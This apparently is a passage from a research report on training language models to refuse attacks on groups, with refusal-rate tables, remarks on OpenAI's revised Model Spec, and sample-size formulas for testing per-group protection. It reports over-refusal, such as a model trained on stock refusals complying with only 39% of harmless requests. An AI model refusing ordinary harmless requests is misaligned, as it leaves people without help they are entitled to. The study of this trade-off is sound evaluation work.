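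*Refuse without Refusal* has the most relevant numbers on refusals. It varied the wording of 256 safety examples, and the table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests after training on each version. The harmless requests are the safe prompts in XSTest, and the last column covers two sets of harmful requests.

| Safe answers in training | Complied with harmless requests | Complied with harmful requests |
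|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal followed by a reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason that names the harmful act | 80% | 4% and 5% |

Explaining what was wrong with a specific request greatly reduced over-refusal but made the models slightly less safe. Safety fell more in Mistral-7B, where compliance with harmful requests rose from at most 1% to between 6% and 8% with the most specific reasons. For attacks on groups, an answer that explains why it is wrong to blame a whole religion for war might lead the model to focus on the claim instead of the religion's name, but the experiment did not test this.

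In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. The company wants models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also reports. But current models don't fully follow the new version, and OpenAI is still exploring how to train them to do so, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026).

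The examples that often accompany written principles can be too easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A coded insult to a little-known group is a harder case than an open insult to a familiar one.

Nobody appears to have tested whether training on principles or reasons protects rare target groups better than training on examples alone. The closest evidence is Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment with kinds of harm. Their safe answers included reasons drawn from written principles, but the reasons did not make up for the lack of variety in narrow training.

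### How to test coverage

To know whether a remedy works, a developer needs results for each group, including groups left out of training. The test should use prompts that differ only in the group they name, and should include harmless requests as well as attacks. *DOG-DPO* (2026) checks for blanket refusal with the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. That number is reasonable for estimating a model's overall refusal rate, but far too small for comparing many groups.

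The number of prompts depends on the size of the gap and on the defense rates themselves. If each group has its own separate prompts, the number needed per group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true defense rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

| True defense rates | Gap | Prompts needed per group |
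|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 5 points | 1,560 |
| 90% and 85% | 5 points | 680 |
| 99% and 94% | 5 points | 210 |
| 99% and 98% | 1 point | 2,300 |

With 25 prompts per group, a test could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more. The last row matters for well-protected models because its one-point gap means that attacks on the second group succeed twice as often.

Group-swapped prompts can reduce these numbers. Kim, Choi and Kim analyzed their paired prompts with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts where the two versions had different outcomes. The number of templates needed is then roughly

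n = 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

where d is the share of templates with different outcomes for the two groups. If 7.5% of the templates succeed as attacks only on group B and 2.5% only on group A, d is 10% and the gap is 5 points. The test then needs about 310 templates. If d is 20%, it needs about 630, which is hardly better than using separate prompts.

Testing many groups raises the risk of false alarms. A developer who compares 40 groups with one reference group and wants to keep the overall risk at 5% needs about twice as many templates as for a single comparison, or 660 when d is 10%. Adding an equal number of harmless templates, to check whether a remedy made the model refuse requests just because they name a group, brings the total to about 54,000 prompts across all 41 groups. A machine can run these cheaply, but the templates need to vary, because 660 near-copies of one insult provide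 much less information than 660 different requests.

The developer can train one version of the model with all the groups and several others that each leave out a different group. Comparing how the models trained with and without Taoists answer prompts about Taoists shows how much the examples about Taoists help. Because both models answer the same prompts, the comparison isn't distorted by Taoists being easier or harder to protect than other groups. Leaving out related groups together, such as all religions, would show how much protection depends on having a similar group in the data.

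Each version needs more than one training run. In *Not Safe for All*, worst-group accuracy at 99.5% standard English had a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points across runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. If protection for a held-out group varied that much in a chat model, a 5-point difference between two single runs would mean almost nothing, however many prompts the developer used.
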